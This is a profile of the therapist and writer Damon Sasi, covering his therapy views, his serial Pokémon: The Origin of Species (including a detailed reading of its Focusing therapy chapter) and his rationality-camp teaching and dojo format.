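# Damon Sasi (DaystarEld): therapist, rational fiction author and rationality teacher

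## His therapy career and his path into the rationality community

Damon Sasi is a therapist, fiction writer and teacher from Miami. His full name is Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, and he goes by Daystar Eld online. He has spent more than twelve years writing a serial novel, *Pokémon: The Origin of Species*, and has taught at summer camps on reasoning since 2017. In a 2026 interview he called himself a therapist "by default" and described his current work as some therapy, some writing and ideas for new workshops.

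The first half of the handle comes from Daystar, the young hero of Patricia Wrede's *Talking to Dragons*, the fourth book in a fantasy series Sasi loved as a child. The series pokes fun at fairy-tale conventions, and he sees some similarity between it and the fiction he later wrote.

That interview is the main source for his early career. The transcript is machine-generated, with some corrections by hand, and the interviewer warns that it still contains errors, so the general outline is more reliable than the exact wording or the round numbers.

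Much of Sasi's work takes place in and around the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong, an online forum about how to think more accurately and act more effectively. The community shares many members with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Many members found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founding writer, in which Harry investigates magic the way a scientist would. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also part of the community, runs workshops that teach techniques of thinking and self-improvement. Anna Salamon, its president, cofounded it. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* gives a reason for the workshops' length of four and a half days: people need about two days to get used to a group of strangers, which leaves two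 and a half for unusually earnest conversation.

### Training, licence and dates

Sasi is a licensed marriage and family therapist in Florida. His profile on the online therapy platform BetterHelp, *Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, LMFT*, gives his licence number as MT3419, but the version cited is from April 2024, too old to show whether he still sees clients there. Two summer camps, ESPR (the European Summer Program on Rationality) and ASPR, also list him as licensed and as a youth and family therapist "by day". ASPR's 2025 staff list, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ASPR Team*, names him as Damon P-Sasi. Both camps' descriptions probably came from Sasi himself, since camps tend to print what their instructors send them. The licence number is better evidence because anyone can look it up in the state's register.

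None of the three pages names his degree. Florida requires at least a master's for this licence, and Sasi says he enjoyed his graduate programme and learned a lot from it, although by the end he hoped half his classmates would never get licensed. In *Philosophy of Therapy* (2020), an essay he signed DaystarEld, he adds that it was an American programme with one dominant school of therapy. He doesn't name the school, but he says it wasn't existential therapy, his own favourite. The family licence suggests it was systemic therapy, which treats a person's troubles as part of the family or group they live in. After graduating he worked in several clinics, and he thought most of the colleagues he worked with for more than a few months were quite good in some ways.

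Sasi seems to have started work as a therapist in about 2011 and to have begun seeing rationalist and EA clients in about 2019 or 2020. These dates are inferred from two of his essays, which open with a summary of his experience. In the earlier one he claims 13 years as a therapist, five of them with rationalist and EA clients, and seven years of teaching. In the later one the figures are 15, "6+" and nine. He began teaching in 2017, so the essays should date from about 2024 and 2026. He counts in whole years, so the inferred dates could be off by a year or so. The 15 years may well include supervised work from before he was licensed.

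### From HPMOR to the camps

Sasi says he also found HPMOR in about 2011. He came across it on Reddit. He had written fan fiction for his own pleasure but had never read any. At the time, he had finished a novel and was looking at editors for it, but after reading HPMOR he decided his novel wasn't good enough and dropped it.

He looked for more fiction of this kind and found very little. He remembers *Luminosity*, a reworking of *Twilight*, and *The Metropolitan Man*, a Superman story by Alexander Wales. Sasi says he then spent four years as a therapist in Miami, writing his Pokémon serial, until an email arrived in 2017. That would put the start of the serial at about 2013, but Wales published *The Metropolitan Man* in 2014, so Sasi is probably remembering several years of reading as one period. HPMOR came out in instalments between 2010 and 2015, so 2011 is possible, but the evidence supports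 only "the early 2010s". He and other HPMOR readers on Reddit also set up a separate forum for this kind of fiction, and in an author's note on BookWyrm, a social network for readers, he invites comments about the serial on his posts in that forum.

By Sasi's account, a reader of the serial emailed him in 2017 to say he was good at teaching its ideas through fiction and to ask whether he would like to teach them at camps. He had to ask what the camps were. He would first attend a CFAR workshop and then teach at ESPR, which EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* describes as a summer workshop for mathematically talented students. He agreed to try it, and has taught ever since at ESPR and at SPARC, the American camp ESPR was modelled on.

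His profession seems to have played little part in the invitation. A reader of his fiction recruited him, and if his tallies are right, rationalist and EA clients started coming to him roughly two years after the camps. He may well have met some of them there, though he doesn't say so.

### Work with rationalist and EA clients

Beyond private sessions, Sasi has also supported this group through Off Road, a project for EA students struggling at university. He set it up with Gavin Leech, who now leads ESPR, and the EA Infrastructure Fund paid for it. As the two explain in *Off Road support for EAs struggling at uni*, Leech suspected that many of these students had trouble with executive function, the abilities people use to start, organise and finish what they intend to do. Sasi joined as "a professional therapist" to work out what that meant in practice. Their survey drew 74 responses. They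 had sought out people with the problem, so the survey couldn't measure how common it was, but they found enough interest to start pairing students as accountability partners. Rethink Wellbeing, a mental-health organisation, later absorbed the project, as Sasi mentions in *Procedural Executive Function, Part 3*. He continued to work on the subject and gave a talk on it at Manifest, a conference popular with the same crowd, according to an attendee's notes in *Manifest 2024 trip* (2024).

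Some people in the community come to therapy afraid that artificial intelligence will soon end the world, a fear few therapists are likely to have trained for. Sasi takes the danger seriously. He thinks society is unprepared for AI in almost every respect, though he says he is temperamentally good at not worrying about things outside his control. If the worry were making someone ill, he would first want to know whether it was causing the distress or worsening a problem that was already there. He recommends that people work out what they can control. He also recommends grieving, which he considers useful preparation for losses that may never come.

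The rationality community has an ideal called heroic responsibility, which means acting as though nobody else will make sure things turn out well. Sasi admires it as a way to run one's own life and improve one's surroundings. But he thinks applying it to the whole world burns people out, because burnout comes from taking on more responsibility than one has the power to fulfill, not from long hours alone. He recommends expanding one's sense of responsibility slowly, as one finds spare resources and allies.

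He doubts that the community creates all of this anxiety. He thinks it attracts conscientious people who would otherwise have found another catastrophe to worry about, and he recalls a young man who longed to study pure mathematics but felt he ought to be handing out pamphlets about climate change. His impressions come from therapy clients, who are more likely to be in trouble than other members, so they are weak evidence of how most of the community is doing.

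### What he thinks therapy is for

In Sasi's ideal world there would be hardly any therapists, because a good circle of friends would provide most of what they offer. People would still occasionally want a therapist for confidentiality, expert knowledge or the view of someone outside their circle. He argued similarly in 2020 that friends, family and self-help books come first, and that therapy is for the problems they don't solve. He defines the job as helping people get unstuck, whether from a mood, a pattern of behaviour or a bad way of dealing with someone else.

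Sasi says good therapists are rare. He thinks a good therapist should be able to help with a fairly wide range of problems, or at least know the limits of their competence. Many don't know their limits, because ordinary practice doesn't show them which clients they are failing. Someone may be excellent with grief or addiction and never find out that they are useless with social anxiety. He has seen therapists do badly even with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a widely used and well-tested method that works on the loop between thoughts, feelings and actions and looks simple on paper. He doesn't think a therapist needs to be cleverer than the client, except perhaps when the problem is very intricate or the client has already done all the obvious thinking alone. He describes the work as slow. A client may repeatedly fail to do an exercise, and then the useful question is what got in the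 way.

The 2020 essay sets out the theory behind this. LessWrong's moderators "curated" it, meaning they picked it out for special attention. Kaj Sotala, who wrote the curation notice, thought "getting people unstuck" suited a community that likes to define rationality as winning.

In the essay, Sasi sorts therapy into four philosophies, a scheme he admits he half made up. Psychoanalysts, beginning with Sigmund Freud, search the client's past for the source of present trouble. Behaviourists focus on the future, pairing experiences or rewarding and punishing actions so that the client will act differently. Existential therapists focus on what the client feels and lacks now, and treat the client as the authority on that. Systemic therapists look at the client's family, workplace or culture, because they think each member's behaviour helps keep everyone else's in place. Sasi is open about his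 biases. He thinks Freud was more a philosopher than a scientist, with little interest in finding out which of his ideas were false, and he is "a huge fan" of the existential school.

Four headings greatly simplify a field that has as many as five hundred distinct methods, or modalities, by one estimate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychotherapy* (2026). Sasi describes modalities as mixtures of the four. He places CBT between the behavioural and the existential. Narrative therapy, in which clients examine the story they tell about their own lives, is partly existential and partly systemic. Solution-focused therapy, which builds on clients' strengths and the people they can already call on, combines the systemic with the behavioural.

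Sasi illustrates the scheme with an invented client, Marge, who is 55 and wants help because her husband has become obsessed with model trains. Questioning reveals that he sleeps, eats, works, sees his friends and looks forward to a grandchild, so he may be fine. Marge is plainly unhappy, though, and the therapist turns to her. A psychoanalyst might wonder whether her father was distant. A behaviourist might help her associate the trains with pleasant things, and an existential therapist would ask which of her needs are going unmet. A systemic therapist would look at what the marriage was like before the children left, and at whether Marge is unknowingly encouraging the behaviour she complains of. Sasi argues that these are nearly four different problems, and that a client who is stuck on one may make progress on another.

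The idea is attractive, and the example makes it vivid. But Sasi doesn't follow Marge through any of the four treatments, so the example doesn't show whether changing the frame helps. He also concedes that individual modalities may lack scientific backing, but maintains that the broad philosophies each suit certain problems. It seems odd to place more confidence in the philosophies, since researchers can test a modality, with its set techniques and typical course of treatment, far more easily than a philosophy.

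### Does rapport matter more than method?

Sasi's most consistent claim is that the relationship between therapist and client matters more than the technique. On his BetterHelp profile, he writes that clients can make progress under any modality only if they want to change and if they trust their therapist and feel comfortable with them. He takes the desire to change for granted and works on the trust and comfort. In the essay, he credits much of the change in therapy to the relationship, and in the interview he says that without rapport, the kind of therapy one tries probably doesn't matter.

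Research on outcomes suggests that the working relationship between client and therapist matters, but not that method is nearly irrelevant without it. Across many studies, clients with a stronger relationship tend to improve more, but the correlation is a little under 0.3, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in results. Some of that correlation may arise because clients who are getting better have reason to like their therapist.

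A reader of the essay, philip_b, raised the "dodo bird verdict", the claim that all properly tested therapies work about equally well. If they all work even though their theories contradict one another, something other than the theories must explain why. Sasi replied that the verdict had less support than people think, and cited a study linked in the essay as evidence that one modality outperforms the alternatives for a certain kind of treatment. The only outcome evidence he describes in the essay concerns Transference-Focused Psychotherapy, a modern descendant of psychoanalysis. He says it seems "at least as effective" as other standard treatments, which is consistent with the verdict.

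His better answer is that even if the verdict is true on average, one client may thrive on CBT while another with the same diagnosis gets nowhere with it and immediately takes to Internal Family Systems, which treats the mind as a collection of parts. He says he sees this in his own practice. If he is right, averages would hide the differences that matter to a particular client. But establishing this would require showing that matching clients to methods beats assigning them at random, and he offers no such evidence.

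Another commenter, remizidae, made the more damaging objection that there is little evidence that talking to a therapist works better than talking to a trusted friend, and that most depressions lift within six months anyway, so people who credit their therapy may be mistaken. Remizidae cited no study, and Sasi asked for one. He was willing to believe that therapy as a whole had done most people little good, since the word covers so many different practices, but he thought informed clients could improve their chances. He answered the suggestion that clients talk themselves into believing therapy worked by saying that the people he meets are quick to complain when it doesn't. He did not address natural recovery, which is a serious problem for anyone who judges a treatment by watching clients get better.

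The objection also applies to rapport. If therapy works mostly through the relationship, a warm and sensible friend should help nearly as much as a professional, and Sasi largely accepts this. He reserves therapists for the intractable cases, where friends have already tried to help. Another reader, maia, added that a paid therapist will be there in the week you need one. By 2020 Sasi had stopped recommending therapy to people unless he could also tell them what to expect and how to spot a good therapist. He wrote that there were "just too many bad therapists out there."

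## Pokémon: The Origin of Species and rational fiction

*Pokémon: The Origin of Species*, the serial that got Sasi invited to the camps, retells the Pokémon video games, in which children travel the country catching wild creatures and training them to fight. In the games, a beaten pokémon faints and soon recovers, but in Sasi's version it may die, and so may people nearby. Red Verres, the young hero, has spent years studying pokémon and doubts some of what he has read about them. He wants to become a researcher and find out where the species came from. He sets out with Blue Oak, who means to become the region's champion and capture or kill its most dangerous pokémon, and Leaf Juniper, a visitor from abroad who wants people and pokémon to live in harmony.

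In his author's note on BookWyrm, Sasi says he wanted to explore how a society could thrive among deadly monsters. Most of his pokémon are about as intelligent as animals, and children learn to survive on their own before their teens. According to *Pokemon*, TV Tropes' fan-edited page on the serial, pokéballs condition pokémon not to attack humans. Anyone who turns a pokémon on people becomes a "Renegade", and the authorities execute Renegades as quickly as they can. Most citizens accept that this will occasionally kill an innocent person, because one Renegade at large could kill hundreds.

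Red works towards his main question by investigating smaller ones. In the first chapter, according to an unofficial site's summary of *Unreliable Predictions*, he reads that a charmander, a lizard with a burning tail, dies if its flame goes out. He objects that the flame may go out because the animal is dying. In the second, *Fallacy of the Single Cause*, he guesses that charmander fire burns an oil, and predicts that smothering an ember fast enough with foam will leave some of the oil behind. A hundred chapters later, in *Conviction*, he hopes to observe an unown, a little-understood kind of pokémon, creating another species. A fellow researcher, Lulie, introduces him to the ideas of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. She argues that even if Red saw it happen, he couldn't tell what had caused it without rival explanations to test. He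 realises that his earlier experiments had the same weakness.

### Origins, length and company

Sasi has written fiction for more than 25 years. Reading HPMOR led him to abandon his finished novel and stop work on everything else that wasn't rational fiction. For a rational story of his own, he considered reworking Patricia Wrede's dragon books, the source of his online name, or *Animorphs*, a children's series about teenagers who turn into animals to fight an alien invasion. He is glad he left *Animorphs* alone, because Duncan Sabien later wrote a version that Sasi considers far better than his would have been. He chose Pokémon because he had loved it as a boy and had spent years thinking about the ways its world didn't make sense.

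The first chapters appeared in 2013. That date fits Sasi's memory of returning to the games for *Pokémon X* and *Y*, released that October, largely because he had started writing. He publishes the serial on FanFiction.net and on his own website, and readers can support him through Patreon.

At one chapter a month from 2013 until the recent interruption, the story would have about 140 chapters. An audio version read by a synthetic voice had reached 121 episodes by March 2026, according to Podstatus' *Pokemon* (2026), and was probably still catching up with the text. One episode, Askwho Casts AI's *Chapter 51* (2025), lasts almost exactly an hour. If that is typical, the recorded part alone is roughly a million words, about as long as the whole Harry Potter series.

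Sasi also helped build an audience for this kind of writing. He and the other HPMOR readers set up a chat server as well as the Reddit forum, though he claims no particular role in either. He co-hosts a podcast, *Rationally Writing*, with Alexander Wales, the author of the Superman story he had admired, and they discuss the craft of "writing stories that make sense". Their guests have included Sabien, who explained his changes to *Animorphs*, and one of the writers of another serial, *Marked for Death*, who talked about how reader feedback affects an unfinished story. They recorded an episode before an audience at LessOnline, a conference for the rationality community's writers and readers, about utopian fiction and why there is so little of it.

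### Rational, rationalist and Brandon Sanderson

Sasi describes rational fiction as fiction written with great care to keep its world's rules consistent and its characters true to their motives. The characters can make even terrible mistakes, as long as these make sense given their feelings, incentives and history. His counterexample is the last few seasons of *Game of Thrones*, in which he thinks people do things because the writers wanted a certain outcome. In rationalist fiction, the protagonists must also reason well enough for a reader to learn from them, for instance by trying to disprove their own hypotheses or remembering that their picture of the world isn't the world itself.

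Fanlore's *Rational Fic*, an entry in a fan-run encyclopedia, instead defines rational fiction as stories whose characters put rationalist beliefs and problem-solving into practice, which is closer to Sasi's second category. The idea behind that category goes back to Yudkowsky, who complained in his essay *Rationalist Fiction* that readers can't do what Sherlock Holmes does, because Holmes has no reproducible method. LessWrong's description of the genre adds that the problem should be fair, so that the reader could have solved it first.

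People often suggest to Sasi that Brandon Sanderson, a fantasy novelist known for magic with strict rules, writes rational fiction without calling it that. Sasi agrees that the magic is well thought out, but he thinks Sanderson cheats, because his characters use some new power at the last minute to save the day. Sasi doesn't name a book, so his claim is hard to check.

Sanderson's own well-known rule is that an author can solve problems with magic only as far as the reader understands it. His admirers would reply that the late surprises follow from clues he planted hundreds of pages earlier. If so, whether an ending is a cheat depends on how many readers could have seen it coming, and readers differ a lot in how closely they read.

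Another reply is that magic doesn't have to be explained at all. Gagne (2014) took up this question in *on rationality and such*, after readers from Reddit and HPMOR pointed out that Gagne's web serial was quite rationalist. Reality warps in that story, and nobody has worked out how its City came to exist. Gagne thought a story could leave this much unknown and still be rational. Sasi would probably agree, since he admits in his author's note that he could neither explain nor build a pokéball. In Sanderson, he objects only to magic that the reader hasn't seen before and that happens to solve the problem.

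By that standard, one scene in his own serial is awkward. When Groudon, a pokémon whose waking sets off earthquakes, rampages, several regional champions fighting together can hardly hurt it. Then Rayquaza, another giant pokémon, arrives and finishes it with one attack. TV Tropes lists this under "deus ex machina" but calls it probably justified, because Rayquaza also stops Groudon in the games. Sanderson's readers would give much the same defence, but it works only for people who know the games. Sasi has a better defence in the aftermath, when the characters have survived but learned that they were helpless. Giovanni, a powerful trainer who secretly runs a criminal organisation, uses the rescue in a speech to argue that all of humanity's achievements are nothing beside the strongest pokémon.

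### A chapter in detail: testing a feeling

The first half of chapter 77, *Focusing*, is a therapy session that draws directly on Sasi's work as a therapist. Earlier, Aiko, a friend who had joined Red's group, ran into a burning building to save the people inside. Red stayed out because he thought the roof was about to fall, and it fell and killed her. Blue blames him, and the group has broken up. Red can use his psychic powers to wall off his emotions behind a mental "partition". He copes while it is up but can barely function when it is down, and he doesn't fully understand what he is feeling.

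His therapist, Dr. Seward, teaches him Focusing, a real technique devised by the psychologist Eugene Gendlin. It is based on the idea that the body reacts to things a person hasn't managed to put into words. The client says aloud possible descriptions of a feeling and notices whether any of them changes a physical sensation.

Seward first shows Red how little the usual words for feelings convey. He remembers being scared and embarrassed when he had to touch a dangerous pokémon, and she would use nearly the same words for her childhood fear of the sea. Asked how it felt, he recalls a pounding heart and feet that wouldn't move, whereas she remembers shaking legs and a knot in her stomach.

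They practise on something easier, his crush on Leaf. He describes it without emotion words, as a balloon full of beating wings in his chest. Seward gives him sentences to try and makes him say each one exactly as she worded it before changing it. "I want Leaf to care about me" has no effect, and neither does "respect me", but the wings flutter harder when he tries "admire me". He almost identifies a worry about what Leaf thinks of his beliefs, and they stop there.

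Then he lowers the partition and thinks about Aiko. He feels a metal plate in his chest and a storm in his head. Saying that he is sad about her death makes the plate heavier. He then says what he has been dreading, that he feels guilty, and nothing happens, even when he rewords it. "But… I have to, don't I?" he asks, and Seward answers, "Do you?"

The plate changes only when Red says he regrets not being able to stop her. It melts into a hot ball in his stomach and a coldness between his ribs. Shame, inadequacy and weakness have no effect on the ball. Seward suggests he try something connected to Aiko instead of Aiko herself, and he thinks of Blue. The ball gets hotter at once. Red is angry that Blue made Aiko feel she had something to prove, and that Blue blamed him when he needed comfort. The cold turns out to be a fear that Blue is right, but Red can't work out what Blue is right about.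 "Coward" has no effect, and he isn't sure whether "not caring enough about Aiko" does.

This is very good teaching. Most of Red's guesses fail, and the failures are useful, especially his guess about guilt, which he had taken for granted. A reader could try the method that same evening, which nobody can do with Holmes's methods. Seward even recommends Gendlin's book and tells Red to take lots of notes.

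The scene is weaker as a lesson in testing hypotheses. A client who expects a sentence to matter, or whose therapist seems to expect it, may well feel a flutter in the chest because of that expectation. Red worries about this before he says the word "guilty". The next day, Jason, a fellow psychic, looks at Red's mind with the partition down and finds it "distinctly more harmonious". That is a real outside check, but one that isn't available outside fiction. Red also wonders whether he will feel worse again in a week, a sensible doubt that some accounts of therapy leave out.

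In the second half, Sasi sets the reader a puzzle. Six psychics try to join minds with an exeggcute, a pokémon made of six separate bodies that think together. One of them gives up, and Rei, another student, suggests that Tetsuo, the second-in-command of the gym where they train, take his place. Then all six can think of nothing but cookies, and nobody admits to having thought of them first. Afterwards someone jokes that it could have been something more embarrassing, and Red feels it like a punch in the stomach. Seward had told him that a clue might come to him through his body like this. Red knows that Rei has been trying to uncover the gym leader's secrets. Sasi stops before Red says what he has worked out, but the reader has enough information to suspect that Rei was testing a way to get at what Tetsuo knows.

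### Readers and listeners

The most favorable evidence of the serial's reception comes from people who have followed it for years, so it probably overstates how well the story was received. According to TV Tropes, Aiko's death strongly affected many readers because she had been in about a third of the story by then. Some readers check the work closely, and Sasi says they point out things he has forgotten. He says he tries hard to keep the world consistent, but he doesn't claim that it is perfectly so.

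Critics of the genre have two main complaints. One, which Fanlore records, is that authors make familiar characters so much cleverer that nobody would recognise them. This matters less here than it would for Harry Potter, since the Red of the games hardly speaks and has little personality to lose. The other is that the magic always seems to suit a hero who is good at exploiting rules. Red has a triumph of this kind when he works out how to catch large numbers of abra, which normally teleport away, and the three friends become rich and famous. But Sasi then shows the price of abra dropping and businesses adapting to the sudden supply of teleporters. He also lets clever ideas fail. In *On the Road Again*, Red starts to calculate the position of a hidden pokémon whose song is putting others to sleep, until a companion points out that some species hear far better than others. The group instead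 sends rattata walking outward and marks where each one falls asleep.

Red is also a lecturer. Blue finds his explanations tiresome, and some readers surely agree with Blue, given chapter titles like "Operant Conditioning".

The audio versions have reached a different audience. Jack Voraces, a professional audiobook narrator, read the first four chapters live in 2022, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pokemon*. Askwho Casts AI began an AI-read version in 2024 and directs listeners to Sasi's Patreon as well as its own. Several of the reviews on Apple Podcasts' *Pokemon* (2024) seem to be by children drawn by the name. One reviewer loves the story but complains that the AI mispronounces "pokédexes" and "pokéballs", and another is annoyed at not being able to get the book. Apple rates the show "clean" and suggests children's stories alongside it, so the swearing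 and the burning building may surprise parents.

### An ending someone else could write

Sasi published a chapter every month for more than a decade. By the time of the 2026 interview, he had been writing only when he could for about half a year, and he joked that he was slowly using up the goodwill he had built over those years. He expected to need about 20 more chapters to finish, which would take nearly two years at the old pace. He has had an ending in mind since the beginning and has hardly changed it, though he has changed much of the middle.

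He would accept another writer's ending to the story if it were really good. He thought AI was nowhere near able to write good fiction, but if it became good enough, he would probably give it the whole book and his notes, then edit the result. He says he writes the stories he wants to read and can't find, and after twelve years on this one, he has others he would like to write.

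## Teaching at rationality camps and the dojo format

Sasi says he has taught at or directed more than 20 rationality camps and has run or helped run about a dozen shorter workshops. He has taught at SPARC and ESPR, and says that since 2023 he has directed WARP, which the organisers of those two camps run together.

### Who runs the camps, and who goes

SPARC is the oldest of the three and has run every year since 2012. In a funding request for 2026, SPARC describes a free ten- or eleven-day camp for about 30 students talented in mathematics and science, three of whom had already been to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its director, Yan Zhang, teaches mathematics at San Jose State University. The camp costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or up to about $450 per student per day. Quantitative trading firms provide $120,000, and SPARC would rather not have them as its only sponsors.

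ESPR began in 2016 as EuroSPARC. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, it takes about 30 people aged 16 to 19 from any country, has a dozen staff, and houses participants free of charge in a sixteenth-century mansion in Somerset, England. FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague, runs ESPR and several similar camps with a grant from Carina Initiatives. FABRIC and SPARC jointly run WARP, which alternates between Europe and America. In 2024 WARP met in Oxford and took people aged 16 to 19. According to WARP, the next one was in California for alumni, with no public applications.

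The camps' early backers wanted to do more than teach clear thinking. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch names the organisers as CFAR and two doctoral students, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. A former student writes in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around CFAR started the camp to interest young mathematicians in effective altruism (EA) and in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, and that its focus has since widened. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA projects, recommended $560,000 over two years for SPARC and was especially interested in making students more aware of EA. According to EA Forum, ESPR had received $510,000 from the same funder by July 2022. Sasi's stated aim for his own workshops is narrower, to teach people to reason well for its own sake, "not tied to any particular outcome or goal".

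### Ten days of classes and karaoke

The sample day that ESPR publishes has three morning classes. One covers Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, and applies it to medical test results. Another is about why talented people so rarely set themselves ambitious goals. The third is about noticing manipulative rhetoric, such as a car dealer's offer that expires tonight. After lunch, everyone goes on a walk to look for things they can't explain, and there is a session on misleading statistics. In the late afternoon, students run their own activities, from frisbee to mathematical logic, and they can do more mathematics at midnight.

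Sasi describes a looser timetable, with classes only in the morning. Staff and students fill the afternoons with improv or puzzle hunts, and the evenings with karaoke or a "Fermithon", where they estimate quantities by rough reasoning. Students at SPARC have built a zip line to carry food between buildings and what the camp says is the largest origami dragon in the world.

ESPR's alumni consistently say that the classes aren't the point, and tend to mention the company and the atmosphere instead. Sasi partly agrees. He calls rationality the "theme" of the camps, something that gives people with very different interests a common purpose.

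### Avalanches and bugs

Two of Sasi's regular classes are Emotions Make Sense and Philosophy of Therapy, which shares its title with his 2020 essay. He has written more fully about a third, which he opens by asking whether loud noises cause avalanches. In *Information Hygiene* (2025), he says he has given this class more than a dozen times. At least seven people in ten nod at the question, he says, and most of the others suspect a trap. He then asks them what they think they know, and why they think they know it.

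The class teaches people to trace a belief to its origin. Sasi asks them to picture their life as a line through space and time, surrounded by a tunnel that reaches about three miles on every side, as far as a person can see on a clear day. Everything they have perceived happened inside the tunnel, and they took everything else on trust. Their beliefs about avalanches, for example, may come from a cartoon. He warns them not to count the same evidence twice, since five friends who all read one viral tweet are a single source. He doesn't expect anyone to trace every belief, because how far to go depends on how much a mistake would matter.

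Snow science supports Sasi about shouting. *Avalanche Triggering by Sound* puts the pressure from a shout at least about a hundred times lower than that of known triggers. But avalanche-control crews use explosives to release snow on purpose, and one reader of Sasi's essay had been thinking of a nearby explosion or a sonic boom. The question doesn't specify how loud the noise is, so some of the people who nod may hold a reasonable belief.

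Sasi argues that nobody can rationally plan to move their beliefs in a particular direction, because the expected change is always zero. Another reader pointed out that a small move one way can still be likely if a slim chance of a large move the other way balances it. Suppose you are 90% sure of something and test it. Nine times in ten the test raises your confidence to 95%, and one time in ten it cuts it to 45%. The average is still 90%, but you'll probably end up more confident.

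For the bugs list, an exercise Sasi took from CFAR, people write down whatever feels wrong in their lives, such as going to bed too late or putting off emails, and try out new techniques on the items. In *A Taxonomy of Bugs (Lists)*, he observes that several bugs often have one cause. Someone who never asks for a raise, lets colleagues talk over them and apologises when they've done nothing wrong may find it hard to assert that their needs matter, and working on each bug separately would leave that cause in place.

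He sorts the causes into five kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest to fix: ignorance, habits, bad frames, hangups and traumas. Bad frames are assumptions people don't notice they are making, such as that they have to earn rest. Hangups are aversions somewhat out of proportion to the situation. For traumas, he recommends specialist books and therapists. He adds that some bugs have no hidden cause. A person woken by the morning light needs blackout curtains, and one who is always exhausted may have sleep apnoea or a 60-hour-a-week job.

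### Why he changed the format

Sasi redesigned WARP for 2025 because he thought people were forgetting what the camps taught them. In *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo*, he rates SPARC, ESPR and CFAR only "okay" at teaching techniques. He says most people leave unable to remember most of the techniques, let alone use them on their own problems. An hour's class is too short for anyone to learn what works for them. He also suspects that the camps spend too little time on the dispositions behind the techniques, and that CFAR's shorter workshops spend even less. He has seen all of these formats change people's lives for the better, though fewer than the organisers would hope. CFAR had not run its main workshops for about five years, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, so he was probably judging the older ones.

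He calls these dispositions generators, because good habits of thought follow from them. He argues that someone with a passion for communication will mostly get grammar right without memorising rules, and will sometimes break the rules to good effect. In 2024 he tried the idea in a couple of "rationality dojos" lasting four or five days. Each of the four generators had a full day at a dojo and two days at WARP 2025, a ten-day programme with eight working days.

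Sasi defines rationality as "an epistemology that minimizes false beliefs", together with a way of acting that achieves a person's goals as fully as possible. The first part alone would favour believing almost nothing, since a person with few beliefs has few false ones, but the second part largely corrects this because it is hard to achieve much without beliefs. In his avalanche class, Sasi himself compares excessive scepticism to an immune system that attacks the body.

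### The nine principles

Each morning, Sasi restated nine principles or had the participants do it. He groups them under three headings.

The first group concerns the space, where people learn by doing, nobody judges them for mistakes, and everyone gives the exercises their full attention, because half-hearted practice cheats the others too. The second group concerns the approach. The dojo has no masters, since a beginner may notice what a veteran missed, and no single perfect form, so people help one another find what suits them. They may ask any question, however basic. The third group sets out the purpose, which is to think more clearly, feel more fully and act more effectively, to develop the art as well as practise it, and to enjoy doing so.

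Sasi admits he didn't always follow all nine principles at WARP 2025. The principle about judgment must have been the hardest for participants to believe, since he called on people at random to repeat what someone had just said. He tried to make this less uncomfortable by telling them he expected them to miss things.

### Four generators and how to practise them

In martial arts, a student drills one punch before learning a sequence. Sasi wanted similarly small exercises for reasoning, which he calls "atomic motions", but he says they are hard to find. Some of the exercises he lists are combinations, which he calls "molecular".

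**Deep empiricism** means testing beliefs yourself instead of leaving all the testing to scientists. Sasi thinks most educated people who call themselves empiricists merely defer to experts. He grants that this puts them ahead of most people, but says no expert can tell you which pillow you'll sleep best on. His exercise for it is paraphrasing, in which you recall what the speaker said, put it in your own words, and ask whether you got it right.

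In an invented example, Priya tells her housemate Tom that she can't face hosting another Friday dinner. Tom assumes she is tired of having guests and is about to suggest cancelling. Instead he asks, "So you'd like a break from having people over?" Priya says no, she loves having people over, but she has cooked for nine of them every week since March. He then asks, "You'd keep Fridays if somebody else did the food?" She says she would. Tom's first paraphrase was wrong, but checking it took ten seconds and kept him from suggesting that they cancel the part she liked.

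The exercise tests Tom's beliefs about what Priya means, not whether she is right, and it fails if she is too polite to correct him. Sasi hopes the habit of checking will spread to other beliefs, which are often harder to check. One of his examples is whether coconut water would help a repetitive strain injury. Someone who drinks it for a week and feels better has learned very little, because the injury might have eased anyway. When a reader raised the same problem about therapy, Sasi left it unanswered.

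**Implicit knowledge** is what people know but can't put into words, such as the sense that something in a plan is off. Sasi thinks some people dismiss it because they are wary of mysticism and con artists, and so ignore useful information. The main exercise is Focusing, which Red's therapist teaches him in the Pokémon serial and which Sasi counts as molecular. He imagines someone who feels an uneasy flutter in the stomach during a meeting where everybody likes a plan. After a few guesses, they realise that the plan relies on suppliers being more flexible than they have been before. They still hesitate to speak, notice tense shoulders, and find that they are afraid of making a colleague look bad. This example supports the method better than most because the person can check the concern with the suppliers. Sasi also suggests tasting a range of chocolates or teas to develop an intuition for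 flavour.

**Aliveness** means being present and aware of what you want, instead of running on autopilot. Sasi interrupts his essay several times to ask what the reader is doing and why. The exercise is boggling, which means looking at something familiar, such as a blade of grass, as though you had never understood it. On ESPR's walk, students might wonder how a wall became discoloured or how people learned to mass-produce chairs. Sasi also has people boggle at their own desires, because someone who doesn't know what they want is easy to manipulate.

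At WARP 2025, held at the Lighthaven conference venue in Berkeley, Sasi asked the staff whether they had a power washer and any rugs that needed cleaning, and they had both. He told participants to try cleaning the rugs, to notice how it felt, and to notice when it stopped being fun and became a chore they were doing automatically. He didn't mind if they carried on after that, as some people find cleaning meditative. The exercise is clever because using a power washer is great fun at first, and the fun probably wears off within the hour.

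Sasi goes too far when he says that a lack of aliveness is the root cause when people struggle with motivation, feel directionless or keep repeating their mistakes. His own taxonomy of bugs is more convincing, because it allows the same problem to have different causes in different people.

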